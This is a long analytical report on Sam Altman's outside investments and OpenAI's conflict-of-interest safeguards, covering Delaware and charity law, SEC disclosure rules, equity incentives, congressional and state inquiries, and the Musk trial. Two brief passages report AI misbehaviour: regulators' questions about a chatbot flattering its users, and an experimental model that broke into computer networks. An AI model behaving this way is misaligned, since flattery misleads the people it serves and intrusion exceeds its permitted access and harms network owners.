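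These accounts are hard to reconcile, because an executive who stayed out of all discussions could not have vouched for Helion to the board or sat in talks with Reddit. Outlook Business was summarising other outlets' coverage and may have made his claim sound broader than it was. The narrow definition is in Altman's quoted words and fits both deals, so it is the better guide to what OpenAI does. Altman doesn't make the final decision on a conflicted deal, but he may suggest it, speak in its favour and, if the board asks him to, help negotiate it.

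"Fully disclosed" is ambiguous too. Altman could have listed Hydrazine's shares in Stoke Space on a yearly form without telling directors that he had begun talks with the company. His testimony and the anonymous claim that some directors didn't know about the talks would then both be true. Yearly disclosures also go out of date quickly for someone who makes a new investment about every two and a half weeks, as Altman did in 2023 by PitchBook's count.

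### Where the process can fail

An ordinary supplier has to persuade OpenAI's staff before any director hears about it, but a company that Altman likes can start with the directors, or with staff who already know he likes it.

The people who assess the deal also work for Altman. An analyst who thinks the battery maker's price is too high may need his support for next year's budget. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion suggests that subordinates have some power, but the audit committee could protect them by hiring an outside valuer who reports only to the directors. No public account of the Helion proposal mentions an outside valuer.

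Directors depend heavily on what staff tell them. According to the 2024 tax return, OpenAI's outside directors each gave the nonprofit an average of five hours a week, and those who served the full year received about $140,000. Five hours a week is enough time to question a proposal closely, but not to work out independently what fusion power or a custom chip should cost.

A director can also stop being independent. The eight independent directors on the 2024 return included Fidji Simo, who took a senior job under Altman the following year. A director who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive, though there is no sign that Simo was lenient with Altman as a director.

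OpenAI added two more outsiders to its boards in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both are chief executives of listed financial companies, so they know how a public company reviews insiders' deals, though it is unclear whether either will review Altman's.

### What Delaware law already requires

OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation, so it is already subject to section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law, which covers deals in which a director or officer has an interest. Delaware's legislature rewrote the section in March 2025. It now shields the interested person from damages, and the deal from a court order undoing it, if any one of these conditions holds:

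- A majority of the directors with no interest in the deal approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts.
- Stockholders with no interest in the deal approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

The board may use a committee for the first kind of approval, and must do so if most directors have an interest. The committee needs at least two members, all disinterested. The section has no minimum dollar amount, so it covers a $50,000 contract as well as a $10 billion one.

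The material facts include the interested person's role in starting and negotiating the deal. If directors knew that Altman owned a third of Helion but not that he had proposed the agreement, they would lack information the statute expects them to have. If they knew both facts and approved the agreement, Delaware law would generally protect it, even though Altman had proposed a deal with his own company.

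A disinterested director must also have no material relationship with the person who stands to gain. Family, financial and employment ties can count if they would reasonably be expected to affect the director's judgement. A director who had money in one of Altman's funds might fail this test even without owning shares in the supplier.

In one respect, a listing would make these deals harder to challenge. Delaware law presumes that a director of a company listed on a national exchange is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found the director independent under the exchange's rules. To overcome this stronger presumption, which private companies don't get, a stockholder who sues must present substantial and specific facts.

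OpenAI's existing shareholders can look into Altman's deals before a listing. Delaware law lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect certain corporate records, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors, and questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers. A stockholder who suspects wrongdoing must show some credible basis for it, and private investors sometimes give up inspection rights when they buy their shares. Requesting the audit committee's minutes on Helion would test the doubters' case more directly than talking anonymously to a reporter. Nobody has reported that the doubting shareholders made such a request.

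### The foundation's duties as a charity

The OpenAI Foundation is also subject to charity law, which is stricter about private gain. Board members of tax-exempt charities may not take a share of the earnings for themselves, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains.

Federal tax law penalises insiders who receive excess benefits from a charity. Suppose a charity pays an insider $10 million for something worth $6 million. The insider owes a tax of 25% of the $4 million excess, or $1 million. If he doesn't correct the excess in time, he owes a further 200%, or $8 million. Managers who knowingly approve the payment can also owe a smaller tax.

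These rules suit a charity's own spending better than contracts signed by a company it controls. If OpenAI Group overpaid Altman's battery maker by $100 million, the foundation would bear about $26 million of the loss through its 26% stake, although no money would have left its own accounts. The foundation's directors have a duty to protect the charity's assets, and they could replace directors of OpenAI Group. But largely the same people sit on both boards, and many of them would be judging their own decision.

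California added conditions when it allowed the 2025 reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This condition would rarely apply to Altman's outside investments, because whether to buy electricity from Helion or shares in a rocket maker is ordinarily a commercial question.

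### What disclosure after a listing would cover

The SEC's $120,000 rule on related-party transactions, Item 404 of Regulation S-K, would apply once OpenAI registered its shares. An S-1 must normally report such deals for the last three full financial years and the current year so far. An S-1 published in 2027 would have to cover deals from the start of 2024, assuming OpenAI's financial year follows the calendar. The first Helion agreement and the Reddit contract both date from that year. An S-1 published in 2028 could leave out both.

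The rule also has a large exception. A person's interest generally doesn't count if it comes only from being a director of the other company or owning less than 10% of it. Shares held by OpenAI's other directors, executives, large owners and their close relatives count toward the 10% limit. The table applies these tests to Altman's best-known cases.

| Deal or proposal | Share of the other company held by Altman's side | Would an S-1 published in 2027 have to report it? |
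| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion power agreements, 2024 and 2026 | About 31.5% | Very probably |
| $500 million investment in Helion | About 31.5% | No, because OpenAI refused |
| Stoke Space takeover | Not reported | No, because the talks ended |
| Reddit data deal, 2024 | 7.6% | Probably not |
| Cerebras computing contract | About 0.05% | Probably not |
| Backing for Merge Labs | None, though Altman is a director | Probably not |

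Item 404 covers completed and currently proposed transactions, so OpenAI could leave out the two proposals that feature most prominently in the Journal report. It could probably leave out the Reddit deal as well, even though Altman's side gained from it. But it might have to disclose that deal if other shareholdings push the total above 10%, or if the omission would make the prospectus misleading, which securities law separately forbids. OpenAI could also choose to report more than the rules require.

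OpenAI's business with its investors and partners could also raise related-party questions, the newsletter Deep Quarry notes. Microsoft is the obvious example, since Item 404 treats anyone who owns more than 5% of a company's voting shares as a related party. The S-1 might include several pages on Microsoft's contracts and only a paragraph on Helion.

Item 404's most useful requirement for the dispute over Altman may be that a company describe how it reviews these deals. OpenAI would have to explain which transactions its policy covers, who reviews them and what standard the reviewers apply. It would also have to identify any reported deal that the policy did not cover or that had skipped the review. Investors would learn much of what OpenAI has kept private about its safeguards since March 2024.

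### Review by the exchange's rules

The stock exchanges also require companies to review these deals, not just disclose them. The New York Stock Exchange requires a company's audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review each related-party transaction beforehand and prohibit it if it is inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders. Nasdaq requires "appropriate review" by a similar body. Both exchanges use Item 404 to define these transactions, so a deal exempt from disclosure is also exempt from their mandatory review. OpenAI would need a stricter policy of its own to cover another deal like Reddit's.

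Both exchanges also generally require an audit committee of at least three independent directors, though a newly listed company has up to a year to fill it. A company can opt out of some other governance rules, including the requirement for a mostly independent board, if a single holder has more than half the votes for directors. OpenAI might qualify because the foundation controls its board, but it would still need the audit committee.

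A listing would also make one kind of lawsuit much easier to bring. Stockholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance the mission, the stockholders' interests and those of others the company affects. While the company is private, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. Neither threshold applies to an ordinary lawsuit alleging that an executive profited at the company's expense.

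### What a confidential filing leaves hidden

InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* noted that OpenAI's finances stay private while its S-1 is confidential. Any disclosures in the draft about related-party transactions also stay private.

OpenAI would generally have to publish the document at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where executives pitch the company to investors. Fifteen days is a short time to check the dealings of Altman, who has 400 investments. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect to release its correspondence with the company, so investors would probably buy their shares before they could read what SEC staff had asked about Altman.

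Ma reported that Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so the draft could stay confidential well into 2027. If OpenAI gave up on listing, it might never publish the draft. In the meantime, SEC staff may know more about Altman's deals with OpenAI than many of OpenAI's shareholders do.

### Disclosure instead of removal

Some of OpenAI's critics want it to disclose more before it lists, but have not demanded that Altman leave. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wrote to the SEC in 2026. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, coalition members Aguilar and Bracy (2026) said the letter urged the regulator to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and what these could cost investors. They argued that the SEC should "pause or condition" the IPO until OpenAI had done so.

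Aguilar and Bracy refer to "undisclosed conflicts", but they don't discuss Helion or any of Altman's other startups. Their main concern is the conflict between the foundation and the investors. The foundation controls the board through a special share of "Class N" stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. It could sell the whole stake and still control the board, and its directors would then have no financial reason to care about the share price. Aguilar and Bracy also say that no independent appraiser confirmed that 26% was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up, so a court or regulator could later order OpenAI Group to give the nonprofit more shares, which would reduce other investors' stakes.

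The coalition came closer to Altman's case in a separate letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026. It asked Bonta to evaluate whether the foundation's structure and its compliance with the 2025 agreement did enough to guard against conflicts, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that evidence from the Musk trial showed OpenAI's leaders judging the company's structure by what they stood to gain. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that a group of state attorneys general also asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings for conflicts of interest.

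The SEC could satisfy only part of these demands. It can delay a registration until the disclosures are adequate, but it doesn't decide whether a company is well run, and it can't use its review of an S-1 to make Altman sell his shares. If investors disliked what they read about Helion in the disclosures, though, they would offer less for OpenAI's shares, which would give the board a financial reason to tighten its rules.

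Disclosure requirements may also become lighter before OpenAI lists. Aguilar and Bracy write that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure in higher-valued IPOs, as part of an effort to "Make IPOs Great Again". They don't say whether the proposal would affect related-party transactions, and the SEC could still change or drop it. If the final rules weakened Item 404, people who prefer disclosure to removal would have to rely more on what OpenAI chose to reveal.

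### What divestment would involve

Selling the investments would remove the conflict, which disclosure can't do. Altman has sold his Reddit shares and given up control of the OpenAI Startup Fund. The Reddit shares were easy to sell because they trade every day. His one-third stake in Helion would be much harder to sell, and other investors might see a sale by its best-known backer as a bad sign. If he has pledged his Helion shares to JPMorgan, he might also need the bank's consent.

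A blind trust, in which a manager controls someone's investments without telling them about trades, would not help much either. Altman would know the trust started with a third of Helion, and he could safely assume it still held most of that stake until he heard about a very large sale.

OpenAI could instead refuse new contracts with any company in which Altman's household owns more than, say, 10%. This rule would be easier to enforce than recusal, because directors would need to know only what the household owned, not whom he had talked to or what he had suggested. Helion is the only company in the trial exhibit in which his reported share is clearly above that level. Helion has never supplied OpenAI with electricity, so a ban on further deals would not disrupt OpenAI's current supply. But if Helion's reactors eventually worked, OpenAI might have to buy power elsewhere while its competitors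 bought from Helion.

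## Whether owning OpenAI shares would align Altman's interests

Selling his outside investments would reduce what Altman could gain from a deal that was bad for OpenAI, while giving him OpenAI shares would make him lose money on it. He currently has almost nothing to lose from such a deal, because he owns no OpenAI shares directly and earns little in cash.

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's tax returns, lists no pay for Altman in 2018, $24,143 in 2019 and $65,638 in 2024. His pay from 2019 to 2024 totaled about $331,000. He also received $48,036 in "other compensation" in 2024, up from $11,044 in 2023. Altman has said he gets "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024). OpenAI reported on its 2024 return that independent people had reviewed and approved the chief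 executive's pay, so the low figure was deliberate.

Altman's only known interest in OpenAI is indirect, through Y Combinator. He called it "immaterial" in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023), but its size isn't public. Even a 0.01% stake would be worth about $85 million at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, far more than his salary but far less than his stake in Helion.

### Why Altman took no shares

Altman told The Information that he had no equity in OpenAI because he didn't need the money. He had also said that OpenAI's board needed a majority of directors with no stake in the company, according to Hu's September 2024 Reuters report, *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*. These reasons are compatible, since his wealth let him go without shares and the board's rule gave him a reason to.

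The rule mattered in November 2023, when the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders. Brockman and Sutskever now have OpenAI stakes worth billions of dollars. If they already held shares then, four of the six directors had no stake, including Altman. Had he owned shares too, only three would have had no stake, which is not a majority. By the end of 2024, however, eight of the nine directors were independent, so Altman could have taken shares and the board would still have had an independent majority.

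Altman testified that he also contributed $3.75 million to the OpenAI nonprofit in its early years, then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI had no shares before 2019, so those interests were probably in other companies. The gifts suggest that he wasn't trying to get rich from OpenAI at the time, but they are weak evidence of his motives now.

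In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit benefit corporation, free of the nonprofit board's control, and that Altman would receive equity for the first time. Taylor said the next day that the directors had discussed equity for Altman but had made no decision and considered no specific figures. Press reports had mentioned a 7% stake, which would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. When OpenAI completed its reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control and Altman still had no direct stake.

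Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman now considers going without equity a mistake. In an interview that Vanity Fair recorded in September 2026 and published on 5 October, he called it "this big trust-destroying thing" and said most people don't think about the world that way. His regret was about other people's suspicion. In the remarks Dina quoted, he didn't suggest that owning shares would have changed how he ran the company.

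He had hinted at the same frustration in 2023, when he said he had wondered about taking "one share of equity so I never have to answer this question again". One share would have settled whether he owned any equity, but it would not have reassured an investor worried about Helion.

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a grant of shares to Altman or a new proposal for one. OpenAI could have made a grant privately, but would have to disclose it in its public S-1.

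### The case for and against a leader without shares

OpenAI's original arrangement made sense because a leader who owns no shares can choose safety over profit without making himself poorer. When Altman put off the listing, partly because of unfinished safety work, the delay cost him very little. Brockman, who has almost $30 billion in OpenAI stock, would have postponed his own chance to sell by making the same decision.

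The usual view, by contrast, is that executives of listed companies should lose money when the owners do. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, that its share price would probably be very volatile, and that patient investors would be happy over time. A shareholder who holds the usual view would find these comments alarming, because Altman was recommending patience to investors whose losses he would not share.

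The two views conflict over a profitable but risky product, because shares would give Altman a reason to release it. An overpriced contract with one of his startups creates no such conflict. It harms both the mission and the shareholders by wasting money that OpenAI could have spent on safety research or kept as profit.

This is where I think the original argument breaks down: it treats a leader without OpenAI shares as financially disinterested.

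Altman has a personal interest in OpenAI's decisions because he can profit from them through its suppliers. Without shares in OpenAI, he lacks only the interest that would push him to get the company a good price.

### A simple model of an overpriced contract

Suppose Altman owns a fraction *a* of OpenAI and a fraction *b* of a supplier, and OpenAI pays the supplier *X* dollars more than its product is worth. He gains *bX* as an owner of the supplier and loses *aX* as an owner of OpenAI, so his wealth changes by (*b* − *a*)*X*.

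Altman's stake in Helion is about 31%. If he owns no OpenAI shares and OpenAI overpays Helion by $100 million, he gains about $31 million, roughly 470 times his 2024 salary. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, he would still gain about $24 million.

The result is different for companies in which Altman has a smaller stake. The table shows how a $100 million overpayment to three companies in the trial exhibit would change his wealth.

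| Supplier and his share of it | He owns no OpenAI shares | He owns 1% of OpenAI | He owns 7% of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helion, 31% | +$31 million | +$30 million | +$24 million |
| Reddit, 7.6% at the time of its 2024 deal | +$7.6 million | +$6.6 million | +$0.6 million |
| Cerebras, 0.05% | +$0.05 million | −$0.95 million | −$6.95 million |

The Reddit row overstates his personal gain, since part of the 7.6% belonged to other investors.

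With no OpenAI shares, Altman gains when OpenAI overpays any company he has a stake in, however small. If he owned just 1% of OpenAI, he would lose money when it overpaid a startup in which he held less than 1%. Shares would therefore be a fairly good remedy for holdings like Cerebras, where the conflict was already minor.

OpenAI shares would be a poor remedy for Altman's conflict of interest over Helion. He would lose money overall when OpenAI overpaid Helion only if he owned more than 31% of OpenAI. That stake would be worth about $264 billion at the March 2026 valuation and would be larger than Microsoft's or the foundation's.

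Only the difference between Altman's percentage stakes in Helion (*b*) and OpenAI (*a*) matters, so selling seven percentage points of Helion would have the same effect as acquiring 7% of OpenAI. The Helion shares were worth about $1.1 billion at the company's June 2026 valuation, while the OpenAI shares would be worth about $60 billion. Selling part of his Helion stake would therefore be a far cheaper way to weaken this particular incentive, if Altman can find a buyer.

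### Valuation, reputation, recusal and taxes

The model includes only the money that OpenAI overpays, but a deal can also change what investors think the other company is worth. OpenAI's proposed $500 million investment in Helion would have added about $9 billion to the paper value of Altman's Helion stake. If he had owned 7% of OpenAI and OpenAI had lost the entire $500 million, his part of the loss would have been $35 million. He would still have gained overall if he could turn only 1% of the paper gain into cash.

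Effects on OpenAI's valuation can also be a reason to give him shares. Suppose news of an overpriced contract lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, or about $8.5 billion. With a 7% stake, Altman would lose about $600 million, far more than the $24 million he gained from the contract. He would lose money on average by promoting the deal if the chance of such a fall were above about 4%. The 1% is invented, and investors might ignore a contract that small. But without shares he would bear almost none of the loss. The possible fall in OpenAI's value is therefore a better argument for paying him in stock than the direct cost of the contract.

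Reputation could restrain Altman even if he owned no shares. He told Vanity Fair that there is no more "stuff" he wants. Asked if he was in it for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. If he meant it, he should worry more about losing that job than about a fall in a stock portfolio. But after he was fired in 2023, he got the job back within five days, so he may not think dismissal very likely.

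Recusal reduces Altman's chance of getting a bad deal approved. If it stopped 23% of overpriced Helion contracts, his expected gain from a $100 million overpayment would fall from $31 million to about $24 million, the same reduction a 7% stake in OpenAI would bring. A review process that stopped half of them would cut his expected gain to about $15.5 million. The model assumes that Altman wants to exploit OpenAI, which nobody has shown.

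Taxes would probably change the size of Altman's financial incentives more than their direction. He would generally owe tax on gains in either company's shares only when he sold them, though a grant of OpenAI shares could itself result in a large income tax bill.

### What a grant would buy and cost

Owning shares might do more to focus Altman's attention on OpenAI than to reduce his conflicts of interest. A 1% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $8.5 billion, roughly twice Forbes's May 2026 estimate of his fortune. Most of his wealth would then depend on OpenAI, so spending time on small startups would usually make little financial sense for him.

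That argument assumes Altman focuses on what makes him money. He says money no longer motivates him much, yet he has kept investing and has borrowed against his shares to invest more. He may simply enjoy backing new technology, or want fusion power to exist. In that case, he would probably have promoted Helion to OpenAI's directors even if he had owned OpenAI stock, and they would still need to check his enthusiasm against someone else's judgement.

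A grant would also take value from the existing owners, including the foundation. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to give Altman 7% of the company, every other owner's stake would shrink by 7%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, put the foundation's equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, excluding its rights to further shares. The foundation would therefore lose about $9.8 billion, and would recover it only if the grant led Altman to make OpenAI about 7.5% more valuable than it would otherwise be. A 1% grant would cost the foundation about $1.4 billion and would need to raise OpenAI's value by only about 1%, but it would leave Altman's incentive to favour Helion almost unchanged.

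## What Congress, state attorneys general and the Musk trial examined

In May 2026, Altman's outside investments came before a congressional committee, a group of state attorneys general and a federal court in Oakland. By early December, none had published a finding on whether the investments had harmed OpenAI. In June, 42 states opened a separate inquiry into the company about ChatGPT's users and their data.

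| Proceeding | Who began it | Main subject | Power used | Public outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House inquiry, 8 May | James Comer | OpenAI's handling of conflicts of interest | Letter requesting a briefing and documents | None announced |
| Letter to the SEC, 12 May | Ten Republican attorneys general | Altman's conflicts of interest | Request to a regulator | No public reply |
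| 42-state inquiry, June | Coalition led by New York | Users, data and minors | Subpoena | OpenAI said it was cooperating |
| *Musk v. Altman*, filed August 2024 | Elon Musk | OpenAI's nonprofit purpose | Federal lawsuit | Dismissed as too late |

### The House Oversight Committee's letter

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May. He theorized that executives might put a nonprofit's money into startups to inflate the startups' value, and gain personally if they owned shares. He wanted to ensure that nobody was diverting charitable donations this way, and said the results would inform possible legislation.

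The Helion proposal fits only part of this theory. OpenAI's $500 million would have raised Helion's valuation more than sixfold, which is the kind of inflation Comer had in mind. But very little of that money could have come from charitable donations, because the nonprofit had built its fortune from $60 million and OpenAI was by then raising billions from investors.

Comer asked OpenAI to provide a briefing and documents by 22 May. The briefing was to come from its chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer "with oversight of" the audit committee. The documents were to include everything since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. He did not ask Altman to testify.

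The request for a briefing was oddly worded, because no officer should have oversight of an audit committee. The committee consists of directors, who are supposed to oversee the company's officers. Comer would have learned more from the director who chairs the committee than from a lawyer who works under Altman.

The documents would be much more useful. The committee's minutes could show whether its members knew about Hydrazine's shares in Stoke Space, and the old and new versions of the conflict policy would show what the board changed in March 2024.

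Comer had little evidence of his own when he wrote the letter. Five of its nine footnotes cite Jin and Clark's article, three cite Reuters or Forbes, and the last cites House rules. He also overstated the role of Altman's investments when he wrote that, according to news reports, directors asked Altman to step down in 2023 because they knew so little about those investments. The directors' notice did not mention investments, and Toner testified that there was no single cause.

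The House Oversight Committee may investigate "any matter" at "any time" under House rules. It could have followed the letter with a subpoena, a legally binding demand, but it cannot cancel a contract or remove a chief executive.

Neither OpenAI nor the committee has announced that a briefing took place or that OpenAI handed over documents, and Comer has not announced a subpoena or hearing on the subject. OpenAI may have replied privately, since it does answer some letters from Congress. When a House Democrat wrote to Altman in August about security incidents involving OpenAI's models, a matter unrelated to his investments, Altman responded within three weeks, though Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient".

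### The attorneys general and the SEC

On 12 May Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other Republican attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC. The other nine represent West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

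Like Comer, the attorneys general relied on the Journal's reporting. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They also argued that his interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's financial performance because he had no direct equity, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a Journal article. That is true, but giving him OpenAI shares would do little to change his incentives over Helion.

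The attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely and wanted the company to disclose more, according to WHK Radio's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted OpenAI to explain how its board had reviewed, approved or rejected deals that benefited Altman's companies, including the failed Helion investment, which the SEC's ordinary rule lets OpenAI leave out of its S-1. They also wanted it to give the board's findings about his candour in 2023 and say how it would manage his conflicts of interest after a listing.

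The attorneys general got involved because public pension funds might have to own OpenAI shares. Many pension funds put money into index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list, roughly in proportion to each company's size. Once OpenAI joined the main indexes, those funds would have to buy its shares whatever they thought of Altman. The attorneys general called them "forced buyers", Bloomberg Government reported. Knudsen mentioned the pensions of Montana's teachers and police officers, according to Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026).

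Suppose a state pension fund has $10 billion in an index fund, and the companies in the index are worth a total of $60 trillion. If OpenAI joined the index at a value of $850 billion, it would make up about 1.4% of the index, and the pension fund would own about $140 million of its shares. If OpenAI then overpaid one of Altman's startups by $100 million, the pension fund's share of the loss would be about $16,000. A scandal that cut OpenAI's share price by 10% would cost the pension fund $14 million, or 0.14% of its $10 billion. The real figures would probably be lower at first, because many indexes count only shares that the public can trade.

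The attorneys general warned of "enormous financial risk". A single overpriced contract would pose a far smaller risk to a diversified pension fund. The warning is more plausible if they meant the damage from a scandal, or if many such contracts went unnoticed for years.

They also argued that full disclosure would let their states' investment funds make informed decisions about buying the shares. Disclosure helps a fund that chooses its own investments, but an index fund has to buy OpenAI even if the disclosures are alarming. The index fund would benefit only indirectly, if other investors read the S-1 and paid less for the shares, or if shareholders used their votes to demand better rules.

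The attorneys general could not order the SEC to act, and the SEC has not replied publicly. OpenAI had not yet filed its draft S-1 when they wrote. They also wanted the SEC to prevent Altman's "apparent misconduct" from continuing after a listing, which it cannot ensure by reviewing an S-1. The Journal noted that the SEC under Atkins was bringing fewer cases against alleged rule-breakers on Wall Street.

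### The 42-state inquiry

A month later, on 12 June, a much larger coalition led by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The states wanted documents about advertising, attempts to keep users engaged, health and consumer data, and the treatment of children and older people. They also asked about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users.

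*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively". The subpoena also covers internal company policies, but Altman's investments are not among its reported subjects, so the inquiry is not evidence that 42 states suspect him of self-dealing. OpenAI may have to describe the inquiry as a risk in the S-1, which could affect the listing.

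In August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into several computer networks. Eight of the ten states that signed the separate letter to the SEC also signed this one.

### Musk's claims and the request to remove Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have led to a court order removing Altman. By the time of the trial, Musk had two main claims. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and argued that its leaders had to keep using the money for the nonprofit's purpose. The second was unjust enrichment, alleging that the leaders had unfairly profited by turning the nonprofit into a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

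OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had supported a for-profit conversion and had wanted sole control. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the evidence was unclear but refused to throw out the charitable trust claim, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial.

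Musk asked for as much as $134 billion in damages, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Later reports put the figure at $150 billion. He also wanted the judge to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and remove both Altman and Brockman. OpenAI called these late demands a "legal ambush". Musk would not have received the damages, but as a competitor he could have gained from the two removals.

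Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). She also made the jury advisory, which left the final decision to her. Even if the jury had sided entirely with Musk, Altman would have kept his job unless the judge later ordered his removal.

### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Associated Press' *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed his claims. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft also failed.

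The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He sued in August 2024, so he could sue only over harm since about August 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken money from Microsoft in 2019. The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off, The American Bazaar reported.

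Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury never got past the first question on the verdict form. The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise or enriched themselves. Musk's complaint accused Altman of self-dealing over Helion, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*, but nobody ruled on that accusation.

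A verdict on the merits might not have settled the questions about deals with Altman's startups either. The central issue was whether early communications between Musk, Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust. The jury could have found that they had not, and cleared everyone, even if it thought the Helion deal was terrible. It could also have found that OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit purpose without deciding whether any of Altman's startups got too good a price.

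The finding about time has even less bearing on the recent deals, which all came after Musk filed his lawsuit. Altman approached Stoke Space in 2025, and OpenAI announced the Cerebras contract and reached its second Helion agreement in 2026. An OpenAI shareholder who sued over the second Helion agreement would be making a different claim, and the time limit for it would have started years later.

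In his closing argument, Molo told jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, replied that every other important witness supported Altman's account and none supported Musk's. The defendants then won on a point that did not require the jury to trust Altman.

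The testimony is more useful than the verdict for judging Altman's investments. It produced the trial exhibit and Altman's narrow definition of recusal. On 11 May Taylor, the current chairman, also testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. This sworn statement addresses the shareholders' concern far more directly than Taylor's April statement to the Journal did. It is good evidence that Altman was not hiding his investments from Taylor. But it is a general description, and Taylor could have known about Stoke Space when some other directors did not.

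### Musk's appeal and his other claims

Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle on appeal because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

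No appeals court had publicly ruled by early December. Musk's remaining claims may be one reason, since a losing party in federal court usually has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case before appealing. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were not part of the May trial. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for those and any other claims without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) described a new order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, though the judge had been sceptical of them.

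In a separate case in Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). If Musk's companies win, OpenAI might have to delay its listing again, but the case does not concern Altman's portfolio.

### OpenAI's replies and the charge of partisanship

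OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit baseless and part of a "pattern of harassment". It did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the letters from Comer and the attorneys general, so its most detailed public answers about Altman's investments came from witnesses at the trial.

Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* accused Republicans of pursuing Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments. Raw Story is a partisan outlet, and it got Comer's theory backwards, saying he worried that the deals were raising OpenAI's value when his concern was Helion's. Its complaint about double standards could still be fair. Comer and all ten attorneys general who wrote to the SEC are Republicans.

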